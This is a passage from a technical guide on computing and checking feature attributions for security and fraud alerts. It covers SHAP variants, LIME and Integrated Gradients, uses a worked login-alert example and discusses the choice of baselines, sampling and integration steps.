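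One reason to share credit like this, as Chen and colleagues note, is that it can reveal when a model relies on a protected characteristic, such as sex, through correlated features. But it can also hide direct reliance. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a removal firm's hiring model that recommends every man and no women, using invented data in which all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional values are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting, although the model does not use lifting. The marginal values are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting.

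Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If the alert has a failed-login rate of 0.9137, there may be no other login on record with exactly that rate. Sundararajan and Najmi show that in the extreme case, where every feature of the alert has a value found nowhere else in the data, all the features get the same SHAP value. Whichever feature comes first in an order identifies the alert completely and gets all the credit, so averaging over orders divides the credit equally. For the login alert, a, b and c would each get about 0.3, regardless of how the model uses them.

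Developers average over similar cases, assume a standard statistical distribution, or train a second model to fill in the missing values or predict the average score. Each method adds an approximation that is hard to check. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large networks pretrained on tables of data for this step.

For most alerts, marginal values with carefully chosen background data seem the better default. An analyst usually wants to know which inputs the model used, and an input that the model ignores always gets a marginal value of zero. Conditional values suit an auditor who wants to know what information the score reflects, including information the model doesn't use directly.

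### Choosing the comparison

The SHAP values for the login alert depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose the reference is a login with no failures from an equally unusual country, so a = 0 and b = 1. It scores 0.2. Switching a to 1 raises the score to 1.0, so a's SHAP value is 0.8. The value for b is 0 because b is the same in the alert and the reference. If the background data consist half of this login and half of the all-zero login, each feature's SHAP value is the average of its values under the two references.

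| Baseline | Starting value | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 1.0 and are correct, but each compares the alert with something different. The all-zero baseline suits an analyst who wants to know why this login looks so different from a quiet one at home. If the analyst already knows that the employee is abroad, the baseline with b = 1 is more useful because it shows why this login scored higher than other logins from unusual countries. The mixed background compares the alert with traffic in which half the logins come from unusual countries, which might describe a sales team that travels constantly, but probably not the whole company.

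If the question is why the company blocked this login when it allowed others, the background should be logins that scored below 0.8. Merrick and Taly did the equivalent with a model that predicts loan defaults, to explain the rejection of a high-income applicant with a risk score of 0.28. The applicant's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each had a SHAP value of 0.00 when the background was all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was only accepted applicants. Someone who used the first background would have concluded that these features played no part in the rejection.

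A background that includes unrealistic cases can be worse. In the data for a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, over 90% of people have no capital gains. When Merrick and Taly filled absent features by drawing evenly from each feature's whole range, nearly every comparison case had some. One person with no capital gains was therefore compared mostly with very unusual cases, and capital gains got a value of −0.79 while no other feature got more than 0.04 in either direction.

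Even with sensible background data, an average can also hide differences between comparisons. The country's value of 0.2 in the last row of the table is the average of 0.4 and 0, and matches neither. Merrick and Taly found a more serious example in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of day had an average value of only 3. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual background rows, it had the largest value of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Before showing an average to an analyst, the software should check how widely the individual values vary.

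### Why exact computation becomes impossible

Each feature can be known or absent, so d features have 2 to the power d subsets, and the formula needs v(S) for all of them. The login model has 8 subsets. Ten features have 1,024, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. With marginal values, the software must score each subset once for every background row, so explaining one alert with 20 features and 100 rows takes about 105 million scores. Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible above 20 features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known efficient method works for every value function.

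One way around this is to draw some orders at random, switch the features on in each order, and average the changes. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. KernelSHAP usually needs fewer model calls for the same accuracy, TreeSHAP avoids the problem for tree-based models, and amortised methods do most of the computation in advance.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any model. Lundberg and Lee found that a particular weighted regression has the Shapley values as its solution. To explain an alert, the software:

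1. Scores the alert and the background rows. The average background score is the starting value.
2. Draws a sample of feature subsets, each written as a row of ones (known) and zeros (absent).
3. Builds an input for each subset and background row, with the known features from the alert and the others from the background row, and averages the scores to get v(S).
4. Gives each subset the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where s is the number of known features and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size.
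5. Fits a linear formula to these results, with the starting value as its constant and one coefficient per feature. The regression minimises the weighted squared errors, and the coefficients must add up to the alert's score minus the starting value.

The coefficients are the attribution. They equal the exact Shapley values if the sample includes every subset. Otherwise they are estimates, and a rerun with different random draws can give different numbers.

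The weights are highest for subsets with very few or very many known features. With ten features, a subset with one known feature has a weight of 0.1, while a subset with five has about 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the subsets with no known features or all features known, so the software fits those two exactly.

If we leave out c, the login model has only two other subsets, {a} and {b}, with equal weights. The regression's two coefficients must add up to 0.9 and be as close as possible to 0.2 and 0.1, the amounts by which a and b raise the score on their own. The sum of those amounts is 0.6 short of 0.9, and splitting the difference equally gives the smallest squared error. Adding 0.3 to each gives 0.5 and 0.4, as before.

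The fitted formula matches the model's scores for the alert and the baseline, but not for logins with only one of the two features. It predicts 0.6 for failed logins alone and 0.5 for the country alone, while the model gives 0.3 and 0.2. An attribution of 0.5 for failed logins therefore doesn't mean that failed logins alone would have produced a score of 0.6.

The choice of subsets affects how quickly the estimates converge. Pairing each sampled subset with its complement, the set of features it leaves out, is a simple way to speed this up. Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods on tree models with 10, 79 and 280 features. KernelSHAP with paired subsets approached the correct values fastest on the two smaller models. On the largest, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable effects did better, probably because many of the other features had almost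 no effect.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional approach, but suggested making the calculation manageable by assuming that features are independent. Standard KernelSHAP makes this assumption, so it outputs marginal values. The term "SHAP values" can therefore refer to either conditional or marginal values.

### TreeSHAP

A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the failed-login rate is above 0.5, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. Fraud and security teams often use ensembles that add up the scores of hundreds of trees. Such a model may use 100 features, but the path to any one leaf tests only a few.

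Whether a case reaches a leaf of a decision tree depends only on the features tested on the way there, so TreeSHAP can group the feature subsets that agree on those features. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the share of subsets of each size that would reach each point, because the Shapley weights depend on subset size. At each leaf, it divides the effect of that leaf's score among the features on the path. It then adds up the results for all the trees, which it can do because Shapley values are linear in the model.

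According to Lundberg and colleagues, TreeSHAP cuts the work from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ steps to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, M the number of features and D the greatest depth. With 100 features and trees ten questions deep, the last factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100, and an explanation takes a fraction of a second. The algorithm needs access to the trees themselves, so a hospital that receives only scores from a vendor's sepsis model would have to use KernelSHAP or ask the vendor to run TreeSHAP.

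TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat absent features differently. The path-dependent version needs no background data. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. This approximates the conditional approach, sometimes poorly. Suppose we replace the login formula with a tree that has the same four scores at its leaves and splits first on failed logins, then on country. Of 1,000 training logins, 900 had few failures and 100 had many. If only the unusual country is known, the algorithm computes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. If 110 of the training logins came from unusual countries, and 20 of those had many failures, the true average score for unusual countries is about 0.35. The algorithm's result is too low because the tree splits on failures before country, so the weights don't reflect the link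 between the two.

The interventional version fills absent features from background rows. It gives exact marginal values for the rows supplied, with no random variation, but computation time grows with the number of rows. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used 200 rows in its experiments. This version is usually the better choice for alerts because the company can choose which rows to compare the alert with, whereas the path-dependent version always uses the training data as the tree divided them.

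Neither version gives credit to a feature that no tree tests. But if the developers train an ensemble on both login logs, some trees may test a and others c, since the two carry the same information. The credit for failed logins would then be split between them more or less by chance, and the split could change after the next retraining.

### Amortised SHAP

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every alert. An amortised method instead trains a neural network, separate from the model that raises the alerts, to output all of an alert's SHAP values in one pass. The best-known example is FastSHAP.

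Training the network doesn't require correct Shapley values. For each past case, the training software picks a random subset S of the features and computes v(S). It then adds the network's current values for the features in S to the starting value, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this sum and v(S). The error weights subsets as KernelSHAP does. A network that minimised this error perfectly would output exact Shapley values for every case.

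A real network's values are close but not exact, so they may not add up to the right total. The software usually corrects this by spreading the difference evenly over all the features. If a network gave the login alert values of 0.48, 0.36 and 0, the total would be 0.06 too low. Adding 0.02 to each would give 0.50, 0.38 and 0.02, so the second log would have a small value even though the model ignores it.

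This approach is attractive because it is fast, which matters when a bank has milliseconds to approve a payment. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare eight variants of SHAP on fraud and other risk models. Even for the variant they learned best, the networks identified the same most important feature as KernelSHAP only about 90% of the time. Accuracy on alerts may also differ from average accuracy, because alerts are rare and the network sees few of them unless the developers add more to its training data. The company should check the network against KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP on a sample of real alerts, and retrain it whenever the alert model changes.

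### What to record

Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting Shapley values also state how they treated absent features and which background data and estimation method they used. For alerts, four choices need particular care, because someone who reads the attribution months later can't work them out from the numbers.

The first step is to choose the output scale, because it affects the SHAP values. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for an event with probability p, and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose a fraud model starts at log-odds of −4, a new device adds 6 and a large payment adds 2. On that scale, the device accounts for 75% of the rise. As a probability, the score is about 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with only the payment, 0.88 with only the device and 0.98 with both. The Shapley values are then about 0.86 for the device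 and 0.10 for the payment, so the device accounts for about 90% of the rise. There is no simple way to convert one attribution into the other. Probabilities are easier for most analysts to read, and the company should use them if it sets its threshold as a probability.

The record should contain the background rows themselves or a way to retrieve them, the dates they cover, and any filter used to select them, such as "scored below 0.8". A description like "recent logins" isn't enough to identify the data.

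The sample count includes both the number of background rows and the number of subsets or orders, and too few of either can change the explanation. With 100 random background rows, Merrick and Taly estimated that the hour of day lowered their bicycle prediction by 10 rentals, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set as background, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 rows. The company should store the interval with each value if it can, along with the random seed so that someone can repeat the calculation.

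Grouping means switching several features on and off together and giving them one shared value. It reduces the number of subsets and prevents duplicates from distorting the result. In the conditional example, the two logs of failed logins, a and c, got 0.2 each and the country got 0.5, so the country looked like the main reason for the alert. Grouping the two logs gives failed logins 0.5 and the country 0.4. Features that describe the same thing, such as two logs of the same failures or 200 yes-or-no columns for the country, usually belong in one group. The company should choose the groups before it looks at any attributions, and record its choice.

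## Computing a LIME explanation for an alert

LIME explains an alert by fitting a simple formula to the model's scores for variations of that alert. The formula is a surrogate model, because it imitates the real one near a single case, and its coefficients serve as the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*

### The algorithm

To explain one alert, the software:

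1. Describes the alert with features that a person can understand, called the interpretable representation. These are usually yes-or-no statements, such as "the email contains the word 'invoice'" or "the login comes from an unusual country", and they can differ from the model's own inputs.
2. Creates variations of the alert by changing some of these features at random.
3. Scores each variation with the model.
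4. Gives each variation a weight, which is higher the closer it is to the alert.
5. Fits a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted scores.
6. Reports the formula's coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation of alert x is the formula g, chosen from a family G of simple formulas, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

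The sum runs over all the variations. The other terms are:

- f is the model, and f(z) is its score for variation z.
- z′ is the same variation in the interpretable representation, usually a list of ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction for it.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of variation z, and D(x, z) is its distance from the alert.
- σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
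- L is the surrogate's total weighted squared error.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any formula with more than K features.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K features with Lasso, a type of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit a formula to those features by least squares. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 variations.

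*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026) gives a typical result for an intrusion alert. The attack made internet time servers flood a victim with traffic. The model's inputs were measurements of network flows, which are exchanges of traffic between two machines. Flow duration had the largest coefficient, +0.210, which is consistent with the long flows these attacks produce.

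### Two explanations of the login alert

The simplest representation of the login alert has two features, failed logins (a) and unusual country (b), each either on (1) or off (0). There are only four combinations, so the software can score all of them without sampling. With equal weights, the best linear formula is

surrogate score = −0.05 + 0.5a + 0.4b

| Failed logins (a) | Unusual country (b) | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
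|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

The surrogate is wrong by 0.15 in every row because a linear formula can't represent an effect that requires both inputs.

The LIME coefficients here equal the SHAP values for the all-zero baseline, because both methods average each input's effect with the other input off and on. The two methods can differ once a joint effect involves three or more features. Unlike KernelSHAP, LIME doesn't require its formula to match the model's score for the alert, so the intercept and coefficients add up to 0.85 instead of the model's 1.0.

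The software can instead keep a and b as numbers and create variations extremely close to the alert, such as a = 0.999 and b = 0.998. Over such a small range the model is almost linear, so the coefficients are its slopes at the alert:

- For a, the slope is 0.2 + 1.2ab = 1.4.
- For b, the slope is 0.1 + 0.6a² = 0.7.

Both calculations are LIME, because the objective does not specify which representation, variations, distance or width to use. Sarpong and Commey sum up this choice as "Which neighbourhood is local?" The second log, c, gets 0 in both calculations.

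The on/off coefficients suit an analyst who wants to know how much each warning sign adds, averaged over cases with and without the other, while the slopes suit one who wants to know how a slightly different login would have scored. Going by the slope for a, the failed-login rate would have to fall by 0.2 / 1.4, to about 0.86, to bring the score down from 1.0 to the blocking threshold of 0.8. The true figure is 0.85. The slopes are useless for large changes, though. They imply a score of −0.4 for the same login without any failures, but the model gives it 0.2.

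### Kernel width

A narrower kernel gives more weight to variations that resemble the alert. For the on/off version of the login alert, let D² be the number of features switched off:

| Kernel width (σ) | a | b | Surrogate's score for the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

As the width narrows further, the coefficients approach 0.8 and 0.7, the drops in score from switching off only a or only b, respectively. They never reach the slopes of 1.4 and 0.7, because an on/off feature can't change by a small amount.

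The LIME documentation gives a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and the software's kernel uses 2σ² where the formula above has σ². LIME explanations are therefore only loosely local by default. With on/off features, a variation that differs from the alert in every feature gets about 41% of the weight of one that matches it completely, however many features there are.

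### Samples, bins and features kept

The default number of variations is 5,000. The software draws them at random, so the coefficients vary somewhat between runs, and using more variations reduces this noise. Narrow kernels need more variations because they give most of them almost no weight. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable version of LIME, proves how many variations are enough for the coefficients to settle. That number contains the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. The factor rises from about 55 at a width of 1 to about 9 million at a width of 0.5. Many alerts probably need far fewer variations than this guarantee requires.

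By default, the software divides each continuous feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training cases. The surrogate then uses only whether a variation falls in the same bin as the alert. Bins make the output easier to read ("failed-login rate above 0.3"), but they can hide important differences. If at least three-quarters of past logins had no failures, the boundaries between the bins all fall at zero, leaving one bin for no failures and one for some failures. With b = 1, a login with a failed-login rate of 0.05 scores about 0.21 and one with a rate of 1 scores 1.0, yet LIME would give both the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

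A company can turn binning off, but each coefficient is then a slope per standard deviation of the training data, as Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for failed logins and 0.2 for the country, the slopes of 1.4 and 0.7 both become 0.14, and the two inputs look equally important. The software also draws variations around the average training case unless the user sets it to draw them around the alert. Alerts tend to have extreme values, so few of the default variations may fall near them.

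Keeping fewer features (the default maximum is 10) gives a shorter explanation but can leave out something essential. If the company keeps only one feature in the on/off login example, the surrogate becomes 0.15 + 0.5a and predicts 0.65 for the alert. The explanation would show an analyst only failed logins, although failed logins alone never cause a block.

### When LIME recovers the right coefficients

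One way to test LIME is to apply it to a model simple enough to understand directly. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, for a linear model and with enough samples, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient, so a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of 0.

However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. In one example, the model computed 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other inputs. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model relies on them equally. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ was 0, while the one for x₁ was still clearly nonzero. Someone who saw only that explanation would conclude that the model ignored x₂.

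That analysis used a simplified version of LIME. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied the default software and found that the kernel width has no effect on LIME's coefficients when the model is linear. For each feature, LIME multiplies the model's coefficient by the difference between the feature's average value in the alert's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. If that difference is zero, LIME gives the feature a coefficient of zero even when the model uses it.

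Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the alert has a value of 1. With four bins, the average is 2.5 in the alert's bin and about −0.83 across the other bins, so LIME multiplies the coefficient by 3.33. With five bins, the alert falls in the middle one. Both averages are 0, and the feature disappears from the explanation however strongly the model relies on it. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with ten features at once, finding that a change from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to 0. Features with extreme values in an alert are less affected because they fall in the outer bins.

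For nonlinear models the width matters again. With a model trained on wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as the width varied. All the coefficients shrank to 0 at extremely narrow widths, where the software's small penalty on large coefficients outweighs the few samples that still have much weight. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. A wide kernel avoids vanishing coefficients but makes the explanation less specific to the alert. It seems sensible to recompute a few explanations with other widths and numbers of bins, and to distrust any feature whose coefficient vanishes or changes sign.

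### Checking the surrogate's fit

The software reports a fit score, R², alongside the coefficients. R² is the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces, and 1 is a perfect fit. In the on/off login example, the squared differences between the model's four scores and their average add up to 0.50, and the surrogate's squared errors add up to 0.09, so R² is 1 − 0.09 / 0.50 = 0.82.

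R² varies widely in practice. The explanation of the time-server attack had an R² of 0.947. Patel used LIME without binning on 120 predictions from a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000. The median R² was 0.545, and about a fifth of the explanations were below 0.5. With binning, the median rose to about 0.62.

A surrogate with a high R² can still match the model poorly at the alert. If the software samples a and b evenly between 0 and 1 and gives every sample equal weight, the login surrogate has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3 and an R² of 0.90. But it predicts 0.75 for the alert, which is below the blocking threshold. The software also returns the surrogate's prediction for the alert, so the company can compare it with the real score.

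If the fit is poor, drawing more samples won't help, because the problem is the shape of the formula. Several changes might:

- Add a feature for the missing effect. In the on/off login example, a third feature for "failed logins and an unusual country together" gives a perfect fit, with coefficients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6.
- Use a narrower kernel on the raw values. This works for smooth models but not for decision trees, whose scores are flat between splits, so that most slopes are 0.
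- Use a different kind of surrogate. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, compare linear regression with decision trees and random forests. A small tree can represent joint effects and still be readable, but a random forest would itself need explaining.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. If the fit stays poor, I would also withhold the coefficients, since an analyst may remember "+0.5" and forget the warning beside it. The company can still rescore the alert with particular inputs changed and report the new scores.

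### Impossible events among the samples

The standard software draws each feature separately, even when the features are closely linked in real data. *HiFi XAI* points out that packet size, protocol and flow duration are highly correlated in network traffic. LIME can combine a packet count of zero from one part of the data with a large byte count from another, creating a flow that carried many bytes in no packets.

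As with marginal SHAP values, the model's score for an impossible input may be meaningless. LIME fits the surrogate to that score along with the others, so the coefficients partly describe how the model handles events that can't happen. R² won't reveal the problem, because the software calculates it from the same samples.

Categories cause a similar problem when each has its own yes-or-no column. Patel notes that LIME can then create a person with two occupations or none. Telling the software that the columns form one feature prevents this, although LIME still draws the occupation independently of age and education.

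El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, changed how LIME draws samples and repaired those that broke stated rules. For example, the largest packet in a flow can't be smaller than the average, and a flow that doesn't use TCP can't have TCP flags. They tested three types of model on four datasets. To measure faithfulness, they replaced highly ranked features with their average values and checked whether larger attributions went with larger changes in the model's output. This correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons. Its average for the neural networks fell from 0.28 with standard LIME to −0.07 with the repaired samples.

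This shows that an evaluation of LIME can depend on how the software draws its samples. Repair may not have made the explanations worse, since replacing features with averages can itself create impossible flows. Rules also leave in events that are possible but would never occur in practice. A company can reduce both problems by drawing linked features together, for instance by taking the packet count and the byte count from the same past flow.

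## Computing Integrated Gradients for an alert

Unlike SHAP and LIME, Integrated Gradients uses the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each input. Neural network software can compute all the slopes for one case in a single backward pass, even with thousands of inputs, so the method suits models that process long logs or sensor recordings.

### Why the gradient alone is not enough

The login alert's slopes from the LIME example, 1.4 for failed logins and 0.7 for the country, do not work as an attribution. Multiplying each slope by the feature's change from the all-zero baseline gives a total of 2.1, but the score rose by only 0.9. The total is too high because the slopes are measured only at the alert, where the model is steepest, and not between the baseline and the alert.

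The opposite error, saturation, is more misleading. Suppose a fraud score rises with the number of payments on a card in an hour, reaches its maximum at 10 payments and stays there. For a card with 40 payments, one more or fewer doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and gives no credit to the feature that raised the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at an input of 2 is zero.

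Alerts are especially prone to saturation because they have high scores. Many models convert log-odds to a probability p in their last step, and the slope of that conversion is p(1 − p). The slope falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, which shrinks the gradients of all the features. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the log-odds for this reason. This removes the flattening in the last step, but not flattening inside the network, as with the payment count.

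### Averaging the slope along a line

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by averaging each slope along the straight line from the baseline to the alert. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where

- F is the model, x is the alert and x′ is the baseline.
- α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the alert.
- ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to feature i.

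A feature's attribution is its change from the baseline multiplied by the average slope of the model's output with respect to that feature along the line from the baseline to the input. For the card with 40 payments and a baseline of zero, the slope is positive for the first quarter of the line and zero afterwards. The average is therefore positive, so the payment count receives a positive attribution.

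For the login alert, the baseline sets all inputs to 0, so every input equals α along the line. The slope for a is 0.2 + 1.2ab, which becomes 0.2 + 1.2α². The slope for b is 0.1 + 0.6a², which becomes 0.1 + 0.6α².

| Position (α) | Score | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Average over the whole line | | 0.6 | 0.3 |

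The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so a gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and b gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The slope for c, the second log, is zero everywhere, so c gets 0. With the same baseline, SHAP gave a and b 0.5 and 0.4. Integrated Gradients gives failed logins (a) more of the joint effect because a is squared in the a²b term.

### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients because it has certain properties, which they called axioms. They doubted that experiments could separate errors in an explanation from errors in the model.

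Completeness means that the attributions add up to the rise in score, here 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. It is the same property as efficiency in Shapley values. Over a tiny step along the line, the score changes by the sum of each feature's slope times that feature's change, so adding up all the steps gives the full rise in score for any baseline.

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the alert and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test when the score has levelled off. Second, a feature that never affects the score must get zero attribution, which is the dummy property from the Shapley formula.

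Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internal calculations differ. Training can produce the same function with different weights, and an explanation should not depend on which weights it produced. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two established methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, gave different attributions for two networks that computed the same function.

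This guarantee does not cover every retraining. Suppose a new version of the login model uses c wherever the old one used a. Both versions give the same score to every real login because the two logs always match, but they are different functions and would give different scores if the logs differed. Integrated Gradients would attribute the whole 0.6 to c instead of a.

### Choosing the number of steps

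A neural network has no simple formula to integrate, so the software computes the slopes at a limited number of points and averages them. With two steps for the login alert, the midpoints are α = 0.25 and α = 0.75:

| | α = 0.25 | α = 0.75 | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.275 | 0.875 | 0.575 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.1375 | 0.4375 | 0.2875 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.8625 | 0.9 |

By completeness, the total should be 0.9. The gap of 0.0375, about 4% of the rise, means the estimate needs more steps. The company can calculate this gap for any model because it only needs the scores of the alert and the baseline.

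The position of the points matters as much as their number. The original formula uses the end of each interval instead of the middle, which gives a total of 1.425 with two steps and 0.918 with 50. Gauss–Legendre integration, which chooses the positions and weights of the points, gives the exact total, 0.9, for this model with only two points. *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for the widely used PyTorch tool Captum, lists this rule and 50 steps as the defaults.

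Larger models often need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps on four language models. About 500 were enough for three of them, but Qwen converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 for it.

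One reason is that the score may rise mostly in a short stretch of the line, which widely spaced points can miss. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound that grows with how fast the slope changes and with the square of the spacing between points. Its method therefore places more points where the slope changes quickly.

Individual attributions can be inaccurate even when the gap is small. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the total, but errors in individual features can cancel. For the model (a³ + 3b − b³)/3, one midpoint step from 0 to 1 attributes 0.25 to a and 0.75 to b. These add up to 1, the correct total, but the correct values are 0.33 and 0.67. Comparing each attribution with the result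 from more steps reveals such errors. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) made this comparison for an image network, using 300 steps as the reference, and found 128 sufficient.

These checks lead to a simple procedure:

1. Score the alert and the baseline. If the scores are nearly equal, choose another baseline, because there is almost nothing to divide. Google Cloud suggests reconsidering the baseline when the difference is below 0.05.
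2. Compute the attributions with 50 steps, using midpoints or the Gauss–Legendre rule.
3. Compare their sum with the difference in scores.
4. Double the number of steps until the gap is below a set tolerance, such as 1% of the difference, and no attribution moves by more than that amount.
5. If the result has not settled at the largest number of steps the company can afford, withhold the attribution.

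With midpoints, four steps leave a gap of 0.0094 for the login alert, just over 1% of the rise, and eight steps leave a gap of 0.0023. A company can use a sample of past alerts to choose a standard number of steps, then check the gap for each new alert and rerun the calculation with more steps if the gap is too large. It should also check its software's limits. Google Cloud recommends starting with 50 steps and increasing from there, but its interface accepts at most 100.

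Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, which makes the method hard to use before an instant decision. Uber runs Integrated Gradients in offline batches on its machine-learning platform, which supports fraud detection among other uses. Spreading the work over many processors cut the time by more than 80% in some cases, but Uber was still exploring how to produce explanations during live scoring.

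### Features that equal their baseline

The formula multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so a feature with the same value in the alert and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. With a baseline of a = 0 and b = 1, the login alert's attributions are 0.8 for failed logins and 0 for the country, as with SHAP. An analyst who doesn't know the baseline could take the 0 to mean the country was irrelevant.

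In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in which an all-zero baseline gives a blood sugar level of 0 no credit for a patient's high risk score, even though that level would be fatal. They found the same problem in image models, where a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels even when they form the object in the picture. They compared several alternatives, including blurred images, random noise and training images, but did not find a best one.

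Alert data can have the same problem. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, trained a neural network to pick out important alerts at Tallinn University of Technology. One input is the average number of times per day that a detection rule fires, which is set to 0 if the rule first fired less than 24 hours ago. The university's analysts named it among the five most important inputs. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients would give this input no credit for any alert from a rule that new, which is when an analyst might most want to see it.

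### Baselines for different kinds of alert data

Zero is the default baseline in both Captum and Alibi, another explanation library, according to Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*. The meaning of zero depends on how the company prepared the data. In a standardised table, where each column has its average subtracted, zero stands for the average event. In the Tallinn data, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, zero stands for the lowest value in each column. In several columns, that lowest value was originally −1, a code for cases such as "more than one port".

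An average event may not match any event that actually occurs. If 3% of payments come from a new device, for example, the average payment has a value of 0.03 in a field that is always 0 or 1 in real payments. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that such averages are common when there are many inputs. It also notes that an explicit baseline has the advantage of making clear which question the attribution answers.

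For network traffic, logins and payments, a real, ordinary event is usually a better baseline, such as the past login closest to the median. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole score. But an attack that the model missed also has a low score, so the company should choose from events that analysts have confirmed as legitimate, where it has them.

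Models that process logs as sequences convert each entry, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues found that an all-zero embedding works well as a baseline for text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Another option is the padding token, which fills unused positions in short sequences. Models usually receive a mask that excludes padding. If the software replaces the alert's tokens with padding but keeps the alert's mask, the model processes the padding as log entries, which it may never have done in training.

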